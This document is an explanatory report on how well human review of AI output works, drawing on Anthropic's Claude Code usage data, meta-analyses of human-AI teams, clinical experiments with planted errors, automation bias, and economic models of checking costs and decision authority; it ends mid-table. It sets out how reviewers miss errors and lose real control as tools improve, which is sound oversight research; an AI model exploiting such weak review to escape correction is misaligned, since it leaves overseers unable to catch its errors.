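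The figures on automatic approval are more dependable than those on who made planning decisions, because a product can record an approval setting directly, while deciding who made a decision requires interpretation. Anthropic compared some of Claude's labels with automatic records and found that over 90% of the sessions Claude labelled as creating or modifying code had changed code. This supports the labels for types of work, but is little evidence that Claude can tell who made a decision. The June study also leaves out sessions that ran inside automated programs, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity, so the 70% applies only to sessions where a person was present.

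There is less evidence from outside the company. In a note to the February study, Anthropic cites research by Sarkar (2025), which found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by agents. This is consistent with the rise in automatic approval, though developers may accept more code because they gave good instructions, not just because they reviewed it lightly. Anthropic also cites a survey by Pan and colleagues (2025), in which practitioners said the agents they had put into regular use were mostly simple and supervised by people. The long unattended runs in the Claude Code data may therefore be far from typical of how businesses use agents.

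### More output than anyone can read

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) describes a workplace where staff use agents for nearly everything. By August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. This study also comes from Anthropic, and it covers people who build the tool and are under unusual pressure to use it. It is better evidence of how very heavy use affects human involvement than of how common such use is.

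Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that the share of employees' interactive Claude sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Agents spent 80% of the elapsed session time waiting for a person. Measured by presence, these employees were highly involved, since the work stopped without them.

But waiting time doesn't show that anyone was examining the output. An agent waits just as long for an engineer who is reading its code as for one who is in a meeting, and the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year before. The volume makes thorough reading impossible for many of them. The study estimates how long a person would need to read everything their agents produced in one week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives these figures:

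| Department | Hours to read one week's agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

A week has 168 hours, and an engineer who spent half of a 40-hour week reading would get through less than 5% of the agents' text. Not all of it needs reading, since agents also produce intermediate notes and code that other programs test. But a person or a program still has to choose what the engineer reads, and the agents were poor at helping with that. One engineer said they asked for help with trivial problems as urgently as with serious ones.

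Employees responded by automating part of the supervision. Some built an agent to sort requests from other agents, and some had one agent review another's output. This reduces the person's workload, but they see only what the reviewing agent passes on. If both agents run on the same model, they may miss the same mistakes.

One product design group used to write short texts for the company's website, including the greetings that users see when they open Claude. In spring 2026 it started using AI to write them, and its members moved on to writing instructions for Claude and tests of its performance. In Baum and Laux's terms, the team is now "on the loop". Its members can influence thousands of outputs at once without having to read any of them.

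## Does human review catch errors and improve the result?

Anthropic's engineers can't read most of what their agents write, but reading more would help only if they noticed and corrected the mistakes.

Researchers can test the value of review by comparing a person who uses AI with a person who works alone. A harder test compares the person and the AI together with whichever of the two does better alone. Suppose a bank gives its credit officer and its scoring program 100 old loan applications for which it knows the right decision. The officer alone gets 70 right and the program alone gets 85. When the officer sees the program's recommendations and makes the final decisions, she gets 80 right. She does better than she did alone, but the bank would have made five more correct decisions by following the program every time.

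This can happen because a reviewer can overturn good recommendations as well as bad ones:

right together = right by the program + mistakes she corrects − right answers she overturns

If a reviewer corrects five of the program's 15 mistakes but overturns ten of its 85 right answers, the number of right answers falls from 85 to 80. A bank that counted only the five corrections would conclude that the review worked.

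The balance also shifts as the program improves. Let *a* be the share of cases the program gets right, *c* the share of its mistakes the officer corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers she overturns. Her review raises accuracy only if

c × (1 − a) > f × a

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of a program's mistakes. If the program is right 70% of the time, she can overturn about a quarter of its right answers before her review does net harm. If it is right 95% of the time, she can overturn only about 3%. A reviewer who keeps the same habits can therefore start doing net harm as the program improves.

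Accuracy isn't the only measure, because some errors cost more than others. Ten wrongly overturned refusals may cost the bank less than the officer saves it by stopping one fraudulent loan. Where the law requires a person to decide, the bank can't use the program alone, so the relevant comparison is the easier one, between the officer with the program and the officer without it.

### Creating and deciding

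In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To combine tests with different scoring systems, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

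People working with AI did better than people working alone, with an average effect size (g) of 0.64. But they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with an average g of −0.23.

The result depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was better to begin with. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks. The table compares two of these tasks with the invented loan case.

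| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications (invented) | 70% | 85% | 80% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People were only slightly better than chance at spotting fake reviews, and the AI scored four points lower with their help than it did alone. They were better at identifying birds, and together with the AI they did better than either did alone. Across all the experiments, working together improved on the better of the two when that was the human (average g = 0.46), but did worse than the better of the two when that was the AI (average g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

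The effect also depended on the type of task. Working with AI led to losses when people had to choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27) and to gains when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The argument that people will remain part of consequential decisions is based on creative work, but its conclusion is about choosing between options. A designer's success with Midjourney may therefore be a poor reason to expect a credit officer to make better loan decisions with AI.

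Only 34 of the 370 results behind this contrast came from creation tasks, and their average gain was too small to rule out chance. Creation tasks went better than decision tasks by a statistically significant margin, but there is weaker evidence that people and AI create better work together than the better of the two would alone. In Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, for instance, people with ChatGPT scored no higher than ChatGPT's raw output.

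Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how people and AI share the work. Someone making a poster can supply the idea and leave the routine details to the generator. In most of the decision experiments, the AI made a complete decision and the person then made another one. A bank could instead have the program add up the applicant's income while the officer phones the employer. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but three experiments are far too few to show whether dividing the work this way helps.

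*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, repeats the analysis for generative AI. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 when eight outlying experiments are excluded.

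The newer analysis gives some support for splitting the work. Where people and AI handled different parts of a task, they did better on both comparisons. The analysis adds less on the contrast between creating and deciding. The AI far outperformed people on decision tasks but did about as well as they did on creation tasks. That could explain the earlier contrast, since people have less room to worsen the result when the AI is no better than they are. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. Experiments that split the work may also differ from the others in unrelated ways.

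AI agents did nearly all of the searching, selecting and data extraction for the new analysis. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and so did a second AI from another company. The second AI agreed with 90% of the decisions on titles and abstracts and 83% on full papers, and found no wrong numbers in its sample of extracted data. The samples were small for a collection of this size, and Vaccaro and colleagues say that models from different companies may make similar errors. The close match with the 2024 results, which they had compiled by hand, is more reassuring.

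### Consultants with a wrong answer

An average over all cases hides what happens when the AI is wrong, which is when a reviewer is needed most. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a task designed to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. The results were first released in 2023 and the model is now several generations old, but the experiment is still a useful test of how professionals handle a plausible wrong answer.

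Researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The consultants received a company's financial data and interview notes, and had to tell its chief executive which brand had the most potential for growth. *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) explains that GPT-4 handled the obvious numbers correctly but missed a crucial clue in the interviews.

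Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants picked the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received the introduction. The gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but nothing suggests the introduction helped. Partners at the firm said the tasks closely resembled part of the consultants' daily work.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also had people grade how coherent and persuasive the recommendations were, without telling them which brand was right. The AI users' texts scored higher, even when they recommended the wrong brand. Wrong answers written without AI averaged 5.3 out of 10, and AI use raised that by an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 points, to around 7. Correct answers written without AI averaged about 6. A manager who judged the recommendations by how well they read would probably have preferred a wrong one written with AI to a correct one written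 without it.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose a task that GPT-4 got wrong, so their experiment can't measure how often such failures happen. On 18 other tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with AI worked faster and produced better results. The researchers are worried because the two kinds of task look equally hard to a person, so a consultant doesn't know when to be suspicious.

### Doctors with planted errors

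The consultants used AI to produce an answer, whereas Biro and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to ordinary review. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the study, in which 20 primary care doctors read 18 AI-generated replies to patients' messages and could edit each one before sending it. The researchers had put serious errors in four of the replies. One misspelt a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

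Each of the four errors was missed by at least 65% of the 20 doctors. Only five noticed the problem with the child's diagnosis. One doctor corrected all four errors, and the other 19 each "sent" at least one faulty message.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited each faulty draft but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as a sign of careful review would have counted these doctors as careful. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

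Twenty doctors from one region are a small sample, and nobody's health depended on their replies. The figures also don't show how many mistakes the doctors would have made if they had written all 18 messages themselves.

In November 2026, *npj Digital Medicine* published a randomised trial, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, which tested whether doctors notice that a tool has stopped working. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises the trial. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. In the last round, they also mismatched the sounds and the visual cues.

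The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse, while 37.5% said so when asked directly.

The physicians must have rejected much of the AI's advice in the last round, because anyone who followed all of it would have got everything wrong. Part of the fall would also have occurred if the AI had been taken away. But most of the physicians apparently dealt with the wrong answers one at a time without concluding that the tool had failed. In a hospital, nobody would then report the fault and have the system switched off.

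Neely lists some limits of the trial. It tested a single diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and most real failures are less abrupt. A slower failure might be even harder to notice, although the trial can't show that.

### A review that worked

Human review sometimes removes most errors. *For the record*, a survey of research on software that writes up medical consultations, cites a case in which review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

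Checking a transcript may be easier than checking a diagnosis, because the reviewer can compare the text with what the speaker said, and a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. Omissions in notes are still hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. A doctor may remember that a patient said ibuprofen when the note lists aspirin, but is less likely to notice that the note leaves out her allergy.

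### Following the machine

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. A credit officer makes an error of commission if she accepts the program's output that an applicant has missed payments, although the file shows that he hasn't. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a forged payslip because the program didn't flag it.

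People failed to correct computer errors before language models existed. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites research from 2004 in which experienced physicians failed to overrule between 33% and 48% of a computer's incorrect suggestions about mammograms.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a more recent mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how much experience matters. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

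| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the tool's suggestions were correct, so a hospital with a good tool might see no difference between a beginner and an expert. The difference appeared only when the tool was wrong, and then even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong.

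The comparison doesn't include ratings made without advice, so it can't separate the benefit of correct advice from the harm of incorrect advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a study of 223 healthcare professionals that does separate them. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while wrong advice reduced accuracy to well below what the professionals achieved unaided.

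However, following advice can be rational. If a tool is right 95 times in 100 and the officer is unsure, accepting its suggestion is usually her best choice, even though she will sometimes be wrong. A reviewer who resists every suggestion would avoid automation bias but lose the benefit of the tool. Doctors sometimes fail to benefit from a good tool. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone.

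How much people rely on a tool seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether anyone holds them accountable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An experiment in which participants aren't accountable for mistakes may therefore overstate how much a doctor who could be sued would over-rely on the tool, though accountability doesn't give her more time to check the output.

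### Attention, style and time

Reviewers who rarely find an error may stop looking closely. Biro and colleagues suspect that this happened to the doctors in their experiment, because most of the drafts were fine. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because people missed errors even when they weren't rare. Four of Biro's 18 drafts (22%) contained an error, the share in Dratsch's experiment was 24%, and the AI was wrong every time in the last round of the heart sound trial. If rarity does reduce attention, reviewers of a tool that errs once in 500 letters could do worse than the doctors in these experiments.

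Dull work can have a similar effect. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between a statistics learning assistant and 159 students for three months. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors disliked the repetition and couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference. This is one of the few studies of review as a regular duty rather than in a short laboratory session, but it examined the tutors' experience of the work and didn't measure how many errors they caught.

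Muddled sentences in a human report often come with muddled reasoning, so people learn to treat good style as a sign of competence. Fluent AI writing removes that clue. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took ChatGPT's fluency, or the presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. The consultants' persuasive but wrong recommendations show why this is risky. It is less certain that fluency makes reviewers miss more errors. Testing this would require an experiment with the same errors in well-written and badly written versions. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea plausible but says that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly.

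According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers who supervise coding agents use similar shortcuts. They treat the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and they assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Both assumptions save time and are often right.

The evidence on time pressure is mostly indirect. In one simulation that *For the record* cites, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half a day editing, and a clinic that bought the software to save time may not allow for it. Biro and colleagues name workload and burnout among the possible reasons for the missed errors. The consultants without AI took about 38 minutes, and those with it finished seven to 11 minutes sooner, perhaps because they hurried or thought they already had the answer. The commentary *The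 limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) warns against relying on doctors' watchfulness to keep AI safe and calls for designs that support it.

### Losing the skill to check

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are less prepared to take over when they are needed. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents. A credit officer who has spent five years only approving a program's recommendations may no longer know how to assess an application from scratch, and her younger colleague may never have learned.

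Single-session experiments can't detect such a decline. Mitchell and colleagues cite signs of it from other settings, including initial evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, and developers who feel distant from code they have to review. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people who worked with fluent AI assistance felt they understood the material well but learned the least. None of this directly shows that reviewers catch fewer errors after years of AI use.

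Dratsch's results suggest that such a decline would leave reviewers less able to correct the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, the very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the inexperienced ones. If the experienced radiologists gained that skill by reading thousands of images unaided, a hospital that has every trainee read with AI from the first day may end up with fewer radiologists who can overrule it when it is wrong.

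### Judging first

The officer could write down her own decision before she sees the program's recommendation. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, because it makes people think the case through instead of reacting to an answer. It should also reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer people see. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on AI.

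In the heart sound trial, physicians who judged each sound before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall than those who saw the answer first. In the last round they did worse, at 52% against 65%, but with 48 physicians in total, that gap could easily be chance. The trial is therefore better evidence that judging first failed to help than that it does harm. A physician who judges first can still abandon a correct judgment when the AI disagrees, and the first judgment may also be wrong if the sound and the picture contradict each other.

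The method also takes more time than any other remedy here, because the officer has to do the whole job before she gets any help. Banks that bought the program to process applications faster would lose much of the time saved.

Training people to use AI is a cheaper alternative, with mixed results. The consultants given an introduction to prompts did no better than the others who used GPT-4, and possibly worse. Learning to prompt a tool may do little to help people question its answers. But *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other recent work that suggests larger benefits when doctors also learn how AI works and where it fails.

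### Explanations and uncertainty

In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together, although an explanation could presumably help the officer see where the program's recommendation went wrong. In the 2026 analysis, people with AI had a larger advantage over people alone when the AI provided explanations.

These results don't necessarily conflict. The newer experiments all used generative AI, which can explain itself in ordinary language, while most of the older ones used other kinds of AI. The gain is also measured against people working alone. If explanations lead people to follow the AI more often, they will do better when the AI is usually right, without getting any better at catching its errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes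 increase trust in wrong recommendations.

*Trusting the Tool* cites the more specific finding that explanations reduce overreliance when checking them is easy compared with solving the problem alone. The officer can check "Refused because the March payslip shows €1,400" by opening the payslip. "Refused because the applicant's overall profile indicates elevated risk" gives her nothing to look up, but may still sound convincing.

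A program can also display its confidence in each recommendation so that the officer can focus on the doubtful ones. In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing the AI's confidence also made no significant difference on average. A warning helps only if it is more likely to appear on wrong answers than on right ones and the reviewer acts on it. Suppose ten of 100 recommendations are wrong and the program marks 20 as uncertain. If eight of the ten mistakes are among those 20, the officer can find most of them by checking the marked recommendations. If only two are, the marks are no better than chance, and she may trust the unmarked recommendations more than she should.

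### Planting errors

Neely supports Mitchell and colleagues' proposal to plant errors among the real cases. Before companies claim that human oversight works, he wants them to measure how often reviewers catch such errors. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, doctors had a favourable opinion of the drafts, and only the planted errors showed how much the doctors had missed.

A bank would need to plant quite a few errors to estimate precisely what share an officer catches. If it plants 20 and she catches 14, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 46% and 88%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. An officer who reliably spots a wrong date may still overlook a false statement about the applicant's income, and whoever plants the errors can only plant the kinds they have thought of. Before the letter goes out, the bank also has to remove every planted error she missed.

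It is less clear whether planted errors also make people more attentive. They would make errors more common, which should help if people miss errors because they are rare. But in the experiments with doctors, the doctors missed most of the errors even though error rates were high.

Faas and colleagues tried to improve the reviewers' work instead. They gave the tutors a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a way to share interesting ones with each other. The tutors found the task more stimulating and liked the contact with colleagues, but remained unsure whether their comments mattered. They had some reason for doubt, since the university used their feedback to update the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't replace a real connection between reviewers' feedback and the system's behavior.

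### Reviewing fewer cases

A reviewer with limited time can either skim all the output or read part of it carefully. Suppose the bank sends 1,000 letters a week, 50 of which contain a serious error. The officer has time to read 200 letters carefully, and she catches 70% of the errors in them. If she skims all 1,000, she catches only 30%.

| What she reads | Errors in those letters | Errors she catches | Errors that go out |
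|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, quickly | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| 200 at random, carefully | 10 | 7 | 43 |
| 200 that the program flags, carefully | 40 | 28 | 22 |

These figures are invented, and the advantage in the last row depends entirely on assuming that the flagged letters contain 40 of the 50 errors. If the flags were no better than chance, she would do worse than by skimming everything.

AI systems that are about equally accurate can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. Presumably, the second system was better at identifying the cases it would get wrong.

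Reviewing a random sample catches few errors, but it can show how often the system fails. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by a scholar named Price to check random samples of medical AI output after a product reaches the market and rely less on a doctor for every case. Such checks could have exposed the failing heart sound tool, since someone comparing 100 of its answers with confirmed diagnoses would see the error rate rise even if no individual physician did. They would not catch a patient's wrong result if it fell outside the sample.

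The bank could combine the two by having the officer read the flagged letters and a small random sample of the rest. In the example, ten of the 800 unflagged letters contain an error. A random sample of 80 would contain one of them on average, so she might need several weeks of samples to learn how often the program makes mistakes without flagging them.

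## Why do people stay involved, and what would remove them?

An officer who reads the bank's letters costs money and misses some errors. The bank may still have reasons to keep her in that role, including some unrelated to errors. Better software weakens some of these reasons much more than others.

### Five reasons to keep a person

The most obvious reason people stay involved is that the tool makes errors. Better models can weaken this reason even before they stop making errors. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives two thresholds for an AI's capability: one above which its advice helps the person, and another above which the person misuses the advice so much that the AI does better alone. The person and the AI together can outperform either alone only if the AI reaches the first threshold before the second. The more the person's information overlaps with the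 AI's, the narrower the range of capability in which working together is best. An officer who reviews an application by reading only the documents the AI has already read therefore becomes unnecessary sooner than one who phones the applicant's employer.

People also stay involved because only they know what they want. Even if an image generator draws hands correctly, the promoter still has to tell it that she wants her saxophonist smaller. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) separates the effort of specifying a task from the effort of checking the result. If a fifth of a 50-hour job is new, a person still spends about ten hours specifying it even if a computer can test the result perfectly, because a test can reject a wrong result without showing what the right one would be. Routine bug fixes with good tests need almost no human effort. Better models can shrink the new part by learning a user's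 habits, as ChatGPT did for the physician who had saved hundreds of pages of writing in it. Some users have nothing definite in mind, like those who turned a cat into a dog to see what happened.

People also stay involved because someone has to answer for the result. Tate and Yang, in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, call this the main reason for human oversight, since the law treats a tool as property, which can't be held accountable. Better models would not remove this reason. But the person responsible for a report may not have checked it. Tate and Yang describe staff who generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes and send it to an expert, who needs hours to correct it. Some overloaded reviewers "let it go" without examining it properly. Tate and Yang estimate that reviewers used to do about 20% of the work on a document and now do more than 80%. These figures are rough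 impressions, and the article draws on an industry panel for business students.

People may stay involved because customers prefer human work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) predicts that some human work will keep its value because of status and human connection. Better models weaken the preference if customers choose human work for its quality, but not if they care that a person made it, just as a good copy doesn't make people indifferent to the original painting. Customers also can't act on the preference if they don't know who made the work, and Russell and colleagues found that newspapers rarely disclose their use of AI. The preference may not extend to decisions, since someone who pays extra for a hand-drawn poster may not care whether a person or a program refuses her loan.

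The last reason is that people enjoy the task. A hobbyist who likes making posters can keep making them however good the generators get. An employee's enjoyment offers less protection from automation. Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, studies workers who voluntarily spend unpaid time on tasks they like. In his model, this doesn't save the employer any wages, and hourly contracts can't stop workers from spending more time on a pleasant task than the employer wants. If a designer spends two hours on lettering that needs 20 minutes, the firm has an extra reason to automate the lettering. Some salaried contracts remove this problem.

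Even before anyone buys it, a machine can also make work less enjoyable. In the model in *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026), publicly demonstrating a machine makes the same work less meaningful for people. If wages rise to compensate workers for that loss, people become more expensive to employ and automation becomes more likely.

### When does a check pay for itself?

Where a person is there to catch errors, the bank can compare the cost of checking with the losses it prevents. Checking an output pays if

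e × d × L > c

Here *e* is the error rate, *d* the share of errors the checker catches, *L* the loss from each error, and *c* the cost of one check. The left side is the average loss a check prevents. Suppose the officer catches 60% of errors and each check costs $10.

| Loss per error | Checking pays above an error rate of |
|---|---|
| $500 | 3.3% |
| $50,000 | 0.033% |

If the tool's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the bank should stop checking output where an error costs $500. Where an error costs $50,000, a check still prevents an average loss of $300, and the error rate would have to fall to about 0.03% before the bank should stop. On this rule, people should stop checking posters long before they stop checking large contracts. If the officer also overturns correct answers, the bank has to subtract the cost of those mistakes from the average loss the check prevents.

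The rule treats *d* as fixed, but a reviewer who rarely finds an error may become less attentive. Suppose the error rate on the $50,000 output falls to 0.1%. If the officer still catches 60% of errors, each check prevents an average loss of $30. If she now catches only 10%, it prevents $5, which is less than the check costs. The bank shouldn't conclude that the tool no longer needs checking, though, because unchecked errors would still cost it an average of $50 per output. A more careful check that cost $20 and caught 60% would be worth buying. It is uncertain how much the rarity of errors alone reduces detection.

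Delay adds to the cost of checking. If letters wait overnight for the officer and the bank loses an average of $20 per letter because applicants go elsewhere, the full cost of a check is $30. The threshold for the $500 error then rises from 3.3% to 10%. A trading program may have to act within seconds. If waiting for approval would cost more than the errors, a person can at most be on the loop.

The rule can also lead to the wrong decision if someone else bears part of the loss. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the bank $100 in lost profit and the applicant $5,000. Checking pays above an error rate of 16.7% if the bank counts only its own loss, but above about 0.33% if it counts both. At an error rate of 2%, a $10 check would prevent an average loss of $61, but only $1.20 of that would be the bank's, so the bank has no financial reason to check.

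High stakes are a good reason to keep a human reviewer, but the organisation that pays for the reviewer may have little incentive to do so, because the person affected by a consequential decision often bears most of the loss if it is wrong. Catalini and colleagues expect companies increasingly to find it "privately rational" to use systems that nobody has verified. Fines and compensation can shift the loss back to the organisation. An employee may have the opposite incentive and check too much, because she would get the blame for an error while her employer pays for her time.

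Catalini and colleagues also expect the cost of having AI do a task to fall faster than the cost of checking it, because checking depends on human time. They point out that the first widely used tools produced chat replies, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds, so early users' habit of selecting and checking is weak evidence about longer work. The jazz promoter's bank can't check a loan file as quickly as she can reject three pictures. Catalini and colleagues' model is theoretical, so it doesn't establish how quickly the cost gap will grow.

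### Prediction and judgment

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treat prediction as only one input into a decision. In their account, automating prediction sometimes makes the whole decision automatic and sometimes helps people make better decisions.

A loan shows the difference. The scoring program estimates the chance that an applicant will default. Someone still has to judge how bad a default would be compared with turning away a good customer. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank $1,000 and a default costs it $9,000. Lending pays on average if

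(1 − p) × 1,000 > p × 9,000

where *p* is the chance of default, which means lending whenever *p* is below 10%. Once the bank has settled on those two amounts, a program can approve and refuse loans without anyone looking at them. The person who chose the amounts still influences every decision, but she did her work in advance.

If the values differ from case to case, the bank can't set them beforehand. Refusing an emergency loan for a wheelchair may matter far more than refusing one for a second television, and someone has to recognise the difference. Better predictions would then improve the officer's decisions without replacing her. Catalini and colleagues doubt that this will last, because they expect AI systems to take over more of the judgment too. A program trained on thousands of her decisions might predict how she would weigh the next one.

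### The right to decide and control over the decision

A bank's officer can keep the final decision and still lose most of her influence over it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how this happens between a superior and a subordinate. It distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision.

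In their model, the superior and the subordinate choose among several projects, some of which would turn out very badly. Each can make an effort to find out how the projects would turn out, and succeeds with some probability. If the superior finds out, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If she doesn't, she approves his recommendation, because it is good for her on average and choosing blindly could be much worse. In that case he makes the decision, although she could refuse.

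Before subtracting the cost of her effort, the superior can expect a benefit of

P × B + (1 − P) × A × α × B

*B* is the value to her of her favourite project. *P* is the chance that she learns the facts, and *A* is the chance that the subordinate does. α (alpha) is the share of *B* that she can expect from his favourite project. Learning the facts herself is therefore worth B × (1 − α × A) more than relying on him.

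Suppose *B* is $1,000. If the subordinate learns the facts 80% of the time and his preferred option is worth 70% as much to his superior as her own, learning the facts herself adds $440. If these figures rise to 98% and 95%, it adds only $69. A sensible superior then puts less effort into learning the facts, so she more often approves what she hasn't examined.

Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, but their reasoning also applies to an officer who reviews a program's recommendations. As the program improves, she has less reason to investigate, and real authority passes to the program while her job description stays the same. This matters even if the program has no interests of its own, because its designers may have trained it to minimise defaults, while she also cares about treating applicants fairly. Nominal review can therefore be a reasonable response to a good tool, and telling her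 to try harder wouldn't remove the cause.

In the model, a superior with more subordinates has less attention for each and loses control over more decisions. Urgency has a similar effect, and she may approve a product without checking it if it will soon be obsolete. When several superiors share the benefit, each may also check less, hoping that another will do it.

When subordinates are human, a superior's loss of control has an advantage, because people put more effort into proposals when they expect not to be overruled. Aghion and Tirole conclude that it can be best for a firm to overload its managers somewhat. This effect on effort doesn't occur with software, so a bank that overloads its officer with a program's recommendations loses control without gaining extra initiative.

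Frequent approval doesn't prove that an approver is powerless. The essay *rubber stamp errors* distinguishes approvers who have lost control from those who never need to refuse because the possibility of refusal already limits what they are sent. An employee, for example, can anticipate what his boss would reject and avoid it. With software, this works only if its makers adjust it to what reviewers would reject. The tutors studied by Faas and colleagues had little influence of this kind.

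### Who should have the last word?

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to an employer who can give the final decision to an employee or an AI. In this version, the AI tries to find the best option for the employer, while the employee may have other aims. For example, a truck driver may know how to get around unusual roadworks but also want to go through a friend's town for lunch.

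The employee decides how much effort to put into learning the facts. His benefit from learning them depends on who has the last word:

- if the AI does: b × (1 − E)
- if he does: b × (1 − β × E)

*E* is the chance that the AI finds the employer's best option, *b* is the value the employee gets from his own favourite, and β is the share of that value he gets from the employer's favourite. Since β is at most 1, he works at least as hard when he makes the final decision. But both amounts shrink as the AI improves, so he becomes less careful either way. Athey and colleagues call this falling "asleep at the wheel".

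A mediocre AI can therefore leave the employer worse off than no AI. In one simple version of the model, the employee works with full effort if there is no AI. His favourite option is worth $90 to the employer, and the employer's best option is worth $100. If the employer brings in an AI that finds the best option half the time, and gives the AI the final decision, the employee's effort halves. The AI then contributes an average of $50 and the employee $22.50, for a total of $72.50. The employer does better with the AI than with the employee alone only if the AI finds the best option more than about 89% of the time.

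Athey and colleagues distinguish four arrangements, according to who has the last word and whether the employer gains from a better AI.

| Last word | Employer wants a better AI | Employer wants a worse AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Replacement AI | Unreliable AI |
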